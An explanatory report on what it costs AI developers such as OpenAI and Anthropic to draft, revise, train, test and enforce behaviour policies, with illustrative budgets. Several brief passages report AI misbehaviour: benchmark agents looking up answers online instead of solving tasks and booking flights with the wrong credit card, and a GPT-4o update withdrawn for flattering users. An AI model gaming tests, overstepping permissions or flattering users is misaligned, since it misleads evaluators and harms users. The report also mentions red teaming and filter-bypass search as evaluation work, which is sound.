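# What it costs to keep AI behaviour policies current and enforced, and whether companies spend enough on it

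## What are AI behaviour policies, and what has to be paid for?

AI behaviour policies are the written rules companies set for how an AI system should act and what people may do with it. They determine, for example, whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, how it answers someone with a medical worry, and whether a customer may use it to send political messages in bulk. Two kinds of company write these policies. Developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train AI models. Deployers, which might be banks or hospitals, use another company's model in their own work or products.

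A written rule has no effect until someone trains the model to follow it, checks whether it does, and deals with the cases where it does not. That work takes staff, processing power (compute), outside help and time, and much of it has to be repeated when the model, the rule or the users change. How much this costs, and whether companies spend enough on it, depends first on what one counts.

### Four kinds of document

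A model specification is a developer's description of how its model should behave, for use in training and testing. OpenAI published the first version of its own, the Model Spec, in May 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor business customers can override, such as refusing to help build a bomb, and a larger set of defaults, such as tone, that they can change. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's text as rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue. This difference probably affects cost, since testers can mark an answer against a precise rule more easily than against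 a character trait.

Usage policies set rules for users rather than for the model. OpenAI's prohibits spam and scams, among other things. Training the model does little to stop a spammer, because a sales email reads the same whether the customer sends it once or a million times. The company therefore has to monitor accounts as well as the model's answers, and that cost falls on a different team from the one that trains the model.

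Safety frameworks address severe risks by committing a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add protections as those abilities grow. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and last updated it in February 2026. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI development. Since December 2025 the company has also had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with the Californian law SB 53 and other regulation, so only some of this spending is voluntary.

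The fourth document is a deployer's internal AI policy, which covers the tools staff may use, the data they may enter and who checks the output. After finding that employees had uploaded sensitive code to ChatGPT, Samsung Electronics adopted a policy in 2023 that barred staff from using such tools on company devices, Bloomberg reported. A deployer usually cannot retrain the model it rents, so it spends money on staff training, approvals and access controls. Developers sell some enforcement tools, such as the audit logs and role-based permissions that Anthropic offers to business customers.

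### One rule from draft to revision

OpenAI has published an unusual amount about one of its rules, which covers how ChatGPT should answer a user in a mental health crisis. Nearly all the figures on this rule come from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's rule on self-harm is short. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm, and told it to say that help is available and to urge users to get help immediately if danger is imminent. The rule also covers indirect signs of risk. If a user writes that they have lost their job, cannot pay the rent and want to know where to buy rope, the model should express concern and give a crisis line, and should not name shops. OpenAI gave the rule its highest level of authority, so customers cannot switch it off.

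Drafting took staff time and outside expertise, and involved far more people than the length suggests. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. For this rule, the company also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of distress and to good and bad answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped over a few months by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI doesn't give their hours or fees, so readers can't work out what the drafting cost from its account.

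OpenAI then trained the model further after its main training run, using the taxonomies to teach it the difference between good and bad answers. This takes compute and researchers' time. The cost of a single rule is hardest to isolate at this step, because one round of training can teach many behaviours at once. Training can also go wrong in ways that require another round. OpenAI says it may lag behind the written rule, teach something that contradicts the rule, or produce right answers for unintended reasons, so that the model fails in unfamiliar situations. Alongside the training, OpenAI changed the product by moving sensitive conversations to safer models, widening access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks.

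OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 model with both automated tests and clinicians. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the automated tests rated the model as following the rule 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, so the result does not mean that 9% of real answers break the rule. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers across all the mental health topics. On self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. This disagreement raises the cost of testing, because a developer that wants a dependable verdict has to pay several experts to read the same answer.

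Automated tests mostly use compute, while clinical review takes expensive human hours. Both can also delay a release, which loses the company time against its competitors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the baseline results. A system card is the report on a model's testing that a developer publishes with the model. OpenAI's standard tests for each new model already covered suicide and self-harm. The company has now added emotional reliance on the chatbot and other mental health emergencies, which commits it to paying for those tests at every release.

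Once the model is in use, even rare problems can involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put weekly users at about 800 million, so the estimate comes to roughly 1.2 million people a week. Classifiers are used to detect these conversations. They are models that label a message or an answer as allowed or not allowed, or in this case as a sign of danger.

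That job is costly because the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a hypothetical classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 450 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A reviewer would have to read about 23 flagged messages to find one real case. OpenAI accepts false alarms because a system that avoided them would miss too many people.

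People review some of the conversations that automated systems flag. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature in which an automated system flags a conversation that points to a serious risk of self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews it, and the company may then notify an adult the user chose beforehand. The automated system uses compute on the traffic it checks, while the team's hours rise with the number of flags.

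The response to a breach depends on who committed it. If a user threatens other people, staff can review the conversation and ban the account, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. At the time of that post, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police. If the model gives a dangerous answer, a classifier may block it, and engineers then have to find and correct the cause. Enforcement also costs companies revenue, because banned customers stop paying and users may spend less time with a chatbot that suggests a break or a call to a friend. The Decoder pointed to this tension between safety and engagement. Companies do not enter these losses in any safety budget. They also face legal bills, though it is debatable whether these are a cost of enforcing the rules or of failing to enforce them. OpenAI has reported that a court joined a number of mental health cases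 involving ChatGPT into a single Californian proceeding.

When a rule changes, part of the work has to be done again. OpenAI added principles for users under 18, which it expects to refine as research and experience come in. It later built a safeguard for risk that becomes clear only over time, and had to check that the safeguard did not make everyday chats worse. Outsiders also find problems to fix. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Later that month OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the newest Model Spec, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. When the taxonomies change, new measurements may no longer be comparable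 with old ones, so a company that wants to know whether its models have improved must also pay to run the new tests on the old models.

### Fixed costs, release costs and costs of use

These expenses grow for different reasons. The first draft of a rule, its taxonomy and the software for reviewers are largely fixed costs, which a developer pays once, plus upkeep, however many users it has. Retraining and testing recur with each model release, so a company that releases models twice as often pays for this work about twice as often. The costs of running classifiers and reviewing flagged conversations grow with use, including use by people who pay no subscription. A few costs recur on a schedule. Anthropic, for example, issues reports on the risks of its systems every three to six months.

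The share of costs that is fixed affects any comparison between companies. A small developer that writes a crisis rule as careful as OpenAI's has to pay nearly the same fixed cost out of far less revenue. For the same reason, the proportion of a fast-growing developer's money that goes to safety can fall even if the developer has cut nothing.

### Why "safety spending" has no agreed definition

Anyone adding up these costs has to decide which are for safety, and companies and their critics have no common rule for that. For example, the whole expense of training a model to follow instructions could count as product development, because customers pay for a model that does what they ask. But the same training teaches the model which instructions to refuse and whose to prioritise, and OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its five values, ahead of minimising harm. Depending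 on how one classifies this kind of training, safety work makes up a large part of the training that follows the main run, or almost none of it.

Cybersecurity spending is no easier to classify. Anthropic's page on its safety commitments also lists its security controls, its checks on suppliers and Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for weaknesses. Strong security keeps thieves from getting a dangerous model, which is why safety frameworks require it. But it also protects the company's most valuable property, and any software firm would pay for much of it anyway.

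Filters can protect both the public and the brand. One stated goal of the Model Spec is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". The October 2025 version barred the model from reproducing copyrighted song lyrics, which protects songwriters and spares the company lawsuits. It also barred most erotica while OpenAI explored ways to allow it for adults, so that limit was partly a product decision. The crisis rule may save a user's life, and it also reduces the company's legal exposure.

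An estimate can include all spending that makes harm less likely, or only spending the company would not have made for commercial reasons. The second approach gives a much smaller figure but depends on guessing what the company would otherwise have done. Outside graders tend to use a broad definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, user privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and military use. The index grades practices, not budgets, but a budget covering the same practices would include parts of the legal, security and public policy departments.

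A percentage depends on which total it is measured against, even once a definition is settled. For example, a hypothetical developer has $30 billion in revenue and spends $20 billion on compute. Of that, $12 billion goes to developing and studying models (R&D compute) and $8 billion to answering customers' requests. Safety researchers use $600 million of the R&D compute, and classifiers on customer traffic cost another $200 million. Of the company's 5,000 employees, 400 work in safety roles.

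| Total | Safety part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $30 billion | $800 million of compute | 2.7% |
| All compute, $20 billion | $800 million of compute | 4% |
| R&D compute, $12 billion | $600 million of compute | 5% |
| Staff, 5,000 | 400 people | 8% |

The highest share is three times the lowest, for the same company in the same year. The R&D figure also leaves out the classifiers, so this developer could double its spending on monitoring without changing the 5%. If it instead doubled its R&D compute and kept its safety work the same, the 5% would fall to 2.5%.

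## What does it take to write a policy and keep it current?

Companies pay people to draft, debate and approve a behaviour policy well before any model has learned it. OpenAI and Anthropic now revise their main documents several times a year, so they repeat this work often.

### Who drafts and who approves

Much of the thinking behind OpenAI's Model Spec happens elsewhere in the company. OpenAI describes a lot of the writing as translation, in which staff make existing work on behaviour, safety and policy simpler and more consistent. A budget for writing the Model Spec would therefore leave out most of the research behind it. The drafters also write a few short examples, usually a hard request with one answer that follows the rule and one that breaks it. They choose examples close to the point where the right answer changes, which takes time because colleagues first have to agree where that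 point is. Outsiders have some say through feedback forms and collective alignment, a programme that gathers public views on how models should behave. Several of OpenAI's September 2025 changes came from that programme.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out a more formal process for changing the company's safety framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The company must publish each version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Even a modest clarification therefore takes time from the most senior people in the company.

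A smaller group wrote Anthropic's constitution. The philosopher Amanda Askell led the writing of the January 2026 version, and the company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments.

### How often the documents change

The table counts the dated versions of five documents. Small changes that a company made without announcing them would shorten the averages.

| Document | Versions counted | Average interval |
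|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | May 2024; February, September, October and December 2025; August and October 2026 | 5 months |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023; October 2024; March and May 2025; February, April (twice), May and July 2026 | 4 months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024; February and September 2025 | 8 months |
| Anthropic's usage policy | June 2024; September 2025 | 15 months |
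| Anthropic's constitution | May 2023; January 2026 | 32 months |

Google DeepMind has since issued version 3.1 of its framework. Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and later replaced it with a second version.

The pace of revision has been uneven, which the averages don't show. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times in the first 29 months, ending with the complete rewrite of February 2026. It then made four smaller revisions in 19 weeks, and still listed the last of these, from July, as current on 2 December. OpenAI announced three versions of the Model Spec between September and December 2025, then none for eight months.

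OpenAI releases new models more often than it revises its rules for them. Its *Model Release Notes* record at least 15 launches between July 2024 and July 2026, or about one every seven weeks. That is roughly three launches for each revision of the Model Spec. The true ratio is higher, because the notes have no launch entry for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. OpenAI also changes models after launch, and altered the style of GPT-5.3 Instant twice in March 2026. Launches continued into the autumn, when OpenAI's *Changelog* for business customers lists two new image models on 4 November 2026 and a model for investigating software vulnerabilities the next day.

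Companies can reasonably update their rules less often than they launch models. Many launches are cheaper or faster variants that need no new rule, and a rule that changed with every model would be hard to learn or test. But someone still has to check at each launch whether the existing rules cover what the new model can do.

### What sets off a revision

New model abilities force the most basic policy changes. When Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By the time it rewrote the policy, they could browse the web, run code and take several steps on their own (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI responded to the same development in September 2025 with rules for agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. Under these rules, an agent must stay within the scope the user has agreed to and should avoid irreversible side effects.

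Better models also make rules obsolete. OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do so in training. In August 2026, OpenAI deleted guidance written for models that predate this kind of reasoning.

Companies also revise their policies to fit their products. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified them to cover how the model should relate to teenagers.

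Incidents are harder to trace, because companies rarely name the event behind a change. In the case of the crisis rule, OpenAI changed the training before the text. It updated GPT-5 to respond better to distress on 3 October 2025, and extended the written rule, which had covered self-harm, to delusions and mania on 27 October. Some incidents cost money without changing any rule. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users, so the fault lay in the training.

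Companies also revise rules that turn out to be hard to apply. At least five of the eight revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger protections become due. The threshold for automated AI research has needed the most attention. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworked it in April and July 2026. The July revision specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Resolving questions like this takes time that senior researchers could otherwise spend testing models.

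### What the law requires

Two US state laws and a voluntary EU code set rules for how frontier developers review their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to bring it closer to California's law, sets similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and to keep a log of changes. They can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026.

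Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do more than an annual review requires. The duty to publish reasons probably matters more, because critics can test those reasons. None of the three sets a timetable for revising a model specification or a usage policy, so a company can leave the rules that most users encounter unreviewed for as long as it likes.

Complying can still add paperwork. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it has to keep two overlapping documents consistent.

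The policy requires other documents. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, and has to update it as it meets or changes them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, and that it removed that goal from the list 13 days later.

The regular risk reports are a much larger job than the policy itself, which is 21 pages long. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misaligned AI alone takes up more than 60 pages. Another section explains how the policy has changed since the previous report, so each revision of the policy adds work to the next report. Anthropic's experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. At least 200 employees must receive the full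 version. The company also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures.

### From new text to new behaviour

OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, so some gap between text and model is deliberate. Closing that gap starts with training data. The October 2026 version has a new section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations, which the German trade publication KIberblick called the most interesting part for business users in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, the section requires the model to adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or revealing private information. To teach that, OpenAI would need examples in which using a memory helps and examples in which the model should ignore it. It would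 also have to look for older training examples that reward the opposite behaviour.

OpenAI says that safety limits, personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. A revision that affects several of them can therefore involve several teams.

The company then has to repeat its tests, which can cost more than the drafting. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with a few examples each, so every new statement needs new examples. OpenAI also concedes that newer models score better partly because it tests older models against rules written after they were trained.

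Reviewers who judge flagged conversations and staff who answer customers' questions also need retraining. Business customers may have to check their own products. For example, the October version moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference. A company that runs agents on OpenAI's models would still want to check whether the change affects them.

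Microsoft has left a longer gap. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. That leaves at least three months in which no Microsoft model has been trained on the code. The delay saves money if critics find a bad rule now, because Microsoft can rewrite it without having to undo any training.

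### Searching the rules for contradictions

Rules that each sound reasonable can conflict. For example, OpenAI's drafters noticed that telling a model to be warm might encourage white lies, so they stated in the rule against lying that politeness doesn't justify white lies. Staff can't find every such conflict by reading the rules.

Zhang, Sleight, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, automated the search. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to favour one value over another, such as a user's freedom to choose over the user's safety. They gave these requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how far each answer favoured each value. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of the requests.

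OpenAI's models share one specification, the Model Spec, so disagreements among them are more telling than disagreements between models from different companies, whose makers may simply want different things. Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to break the spec frequently. The researchers traced many of these cases to rules that contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way. The AI models they used as graders agreed only moderately on which answers broke the rules. Some of the apparent violations therefore depend on how the grader interprets the text, which is a problem for a company that wants to train or test models against it.

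The method is cheap by a developer's standards, because most of the work is compute. People still have to meet to decide which of two conflicting rules should win. A new edition doesn't necessarily help either. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec have obvious answers, and so don't show a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

### An illustrative estimate for one revision

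No developer has published how many hours a revision takes, so the figures below are assumptions. They are for a mid-sized change to a model specification, such as a new section with matching tests and training.

| Task | Assumed people and hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Collect problems and decide what to change | 3 people, 40 hours each | 120 |
| Draft the text and examples | 4 people, 60 hours each | 240 |
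| Comment from other departments | 40 people, 4 hours each | 160 |
| Outside experts | 20 people, 10 hours each | 200 |
| Approval | 12 people, 5 hours each | 60 |
| Prepare and check training data | 6 people, 80 hours each | 480 |
| Train the model and study the results | 4 people, 60 hours each | 240 |
| Write and run new tests | 5 people, 60 hours each | 300 |
| Write guidance for staff and customers | 5 people, 24 hours each | 120 |
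| Train reviewers | 100 people, 2 hours each | 200 |
| **All tasks** | | **2,120** |

On these assumptions, writing the text takes 780 hours, a little over a third of the total. The whole revision takes slightly more than one person's working year and costs about $424,000 at $200 an hour. A company that revises its specification every five months would spend about $1 million a year. Frontier researchers can cost far more than $200 an hour, but even at $1,000 an hour the annual cost would be about $5 million, which is less than 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $30 billion in revenue.

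The estimate leaves out compute, delays to a release and the research behind the rule. The crisis rule would also have cost more, because more than 170 clinicians worked on it. Still, the estimated hours would have to be too low by a very large factor before a frontier developer couldn't afford to keep its rules current. But the same $1 million would be 5% of revenue for a small company that brings in $20 million.

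### When a revision lowers the bill

Carrying out a policy can cost a company far more than writing it, and a revision can reduce what the company has committed to do. Anthropic has made several such revisions. In October 2024 it doubled the time allowed between full assessments of its models, from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also dropped a rule that set aside a fixed 1% of compute for drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks the standard addressed. These reasons are plausible, but each change also saved work, and outsiders can't tell which consideration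 mattered more.

The biggest change in the February 2026 rewrite was the removal of Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had included that commitment, along with a footnote saying Anthropic could lower its required protections if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk. The rewrite also separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

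Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. The policy doesn't require a pause in what is probably the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company.

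Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also found its thresholds too ambiguous to persuade others to act, and saw little progress towards federal safety regulation in the US. Anthropic said it had managed its existing protections at reasonable cost, but thought the next levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic chose to change its promise openly rather than keep it and define the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It also took on new recurring work on risk reports and the roadmap.

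Chris Painter of METR, an external evaluator, was less comfortable with the rewrite. He told TIME it showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were failing to keep up with what models can do. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would raise the alarm. Another problem with the argument from competition is that if every developer makes its restraint depend on the others, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none has to stop. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

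Delaying a model's release would cost much more than drafting the policy. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the revenue of the developer with $30 billion a year. Each month of delay would cost it about $250 million, or 50 times the higher estimate for a year of revisions. Some of that revenue would arrive later, but a competitor might take the rest.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, judging by what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company normally had to have stricter protections in place before going further once it crossed a threshold. Under the current policy,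 crossing one mainly leads to more reporting, and to an outside review if Anthropic withholds important parts of a report on a model that has crossed the threshold.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. So a company can bear the cost of a pause without a binding promise. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents these steps as voluntary, and Anthropic could end them without revising its policy.

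## What does it cost to test whether a model follows its rules?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to test whether it follows the rules and whether it has become capable enough to need stronger protections. Asking a chatbot one question costs a few cents at most. In 2025, running an agent on one task cost about $2, and a laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million.

### Turning a rule into test cases

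A rule such as OpenAI's on self-harm is too general to test directly. Someone has to write requests that the rule applies to, and describe what a good answer to each would contain. Borderline cases are the most useful and take the longest to write, as with the Model Spec's own examples.

The number of test cases a developer needs depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. If a model breaks a rule in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* test conversations reveal no breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*p*. A developer therefore needs about 300 test conversations without a breach to be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 100 conversations, and about 3,000 for less than once in 1,000. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. A failure rate of one in 1,000 among them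 could affect around 1,200 people a week. The formula assumes that the test cases resemble real conversations, which deliberately difficult cases do not.

Some published cost estimates for writing tests come from biology, where developers test for dangerous knowledge rather than broken rules. METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests, cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse such tests on every new model as long as the results remain informative. A low score used to be good evidence that a model couldn't help much with a weapon. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, so developers needed other evidence.

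### Running the tests, and running them again

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of agent tasks, including coding, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The cost per run varied widely because the most expensive model cost more than 100 times as much as the cheapest for the same amount of text.

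Later prices are similar or higher. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the median cost of testing one agent on eight sets of tasks from that leaderboard was about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version that includes images. Developers may make dozens of passes while working on a model. Thirty passes at $500 each would cost $15,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a frontier developer.

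Outsiders pay these prices, and a developer testing its own model probably pays less. The tests also measure a model's skill rather than whether it follows rules. But testing whether an agent stays within its permissions would need the same kind of run, so the prices are a reasonable guide.

Models can respond differently to the same request, so testers repeat each case. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, gives each agent five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 runs. Small tests can still mislead. A score of 70% on a test of 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that a test may be unable to settle whether one agent is more accurate than another. Repeating the same 50 tasks reduces the noise from the model's variability, but the developer has to pay for new cases to learn how the model behaves in situations those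 tasks leave out.

### Grading the answers

Software can check whether a program runs, but deciding whether an answer to a distressed user was good enough takes judgement. If three clinicians each spent ten minutes on every one of the roughly 1,800 answers in OpenAI's mental health review, the work would take 900 hours and cost $180,000 at $200 an hour.

AI graders are far cheaper, but people have to check that they are reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a statistical method for doing this in July 2025. Automatic scoring can also be too generous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

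A correct final answer can also hide the fact that an agent broke a rule. Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search the records of their runs and found that some agents had looked up the answers online instead of solving the task, while others had used the wrong credit card to book flights. The search also found leaked test data in one agent's set-up, which invalidated results that had been expensive to produce.

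### A worked example

The cost of testing one rule is roughly:

cases × repeats × (price per run + share graded by people × cost of grading one run)

The table applies this to three kinds of rule. All the inputs are assumptions, though $2 per run is close to the leaderboard's average. Two people grade each run in the human sample, at $200 an hour.

| | Chat answer | Short agent task | Long agent task |
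|---|---|---|---|
| Cases × repeats | 600 × 5 | 600 × 5 | 100 × 5 |
| Price per run | $0.02 | $2 | $100 |
| Cost of all runs | $60 | $6,000 | $50,000 |
| Share graded by people | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Time per grader per run | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Cost of human grading | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$10,060** | **$36,000** | **$90,000** |

Human review makes up most of the cost of testing chat answers and short tasks, even though people read only a tenth of the results. If people read every short agent run, the total would rise from $36,000 to $306,000.

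A developer with 100 rules of the middle kind would spend $3.6 million testing each release. With a release every seven weeks, it would spend about $27 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion. The estimate leaves out the cost of writing the cases, AI grading, and the staff who maintain the tests and investigate failures.

### Red teaming and outside evaluators

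Red teaming is harder to budget for because it has no fixed list of cases. Testers keep looking for a way past the rules until they find one or run out of time, so better protections make each discovery more expensive. Anthropic said in August 2025 that staff and outsiders attack its models, a separate team probes the topics in its usage policy, and private bug bounties reward people who report weaknesses. It gave no prices. Ten specialists working for two weeks would cost $160,000 at the hourly rate used above. A bounty limits what the company pays for failed attempts, but its staff still have to reproduce and assess the reports.

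External evaluations can cost a developer even less. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement, using five tasks and ten business days of access, to see whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. It did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess whether the model was aligned. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both evaluations before METR approved them. Tests like these are useful, but their low price reflects their narrow scope.

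A deeper assessment takes far more labour. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. If the team had four full-time members, their time would cost about $350,000 at $200 an hour.

The extra work produced a partly independent judgement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*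 (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers, so a larger budget would not have solved this problem.

### An expensive test: 153 novices in a laboratory

Safety frameworks require stronger protections once a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Benchmarks measure a model's knowledge, but not whether a beginner can use that knowledge in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly.

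The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that represent the process of making a virus from a genetic sequence. The trial measured what the models could do without safety classifiers.

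In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

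The trial therefore gives some evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also did not test experts, or whether a novice could obtain materials and carry out a whole project alone. The tasks were separate and partly simplified, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

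METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, which works out at about $12,400 per participant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Latest from the FMF* that it funded the trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

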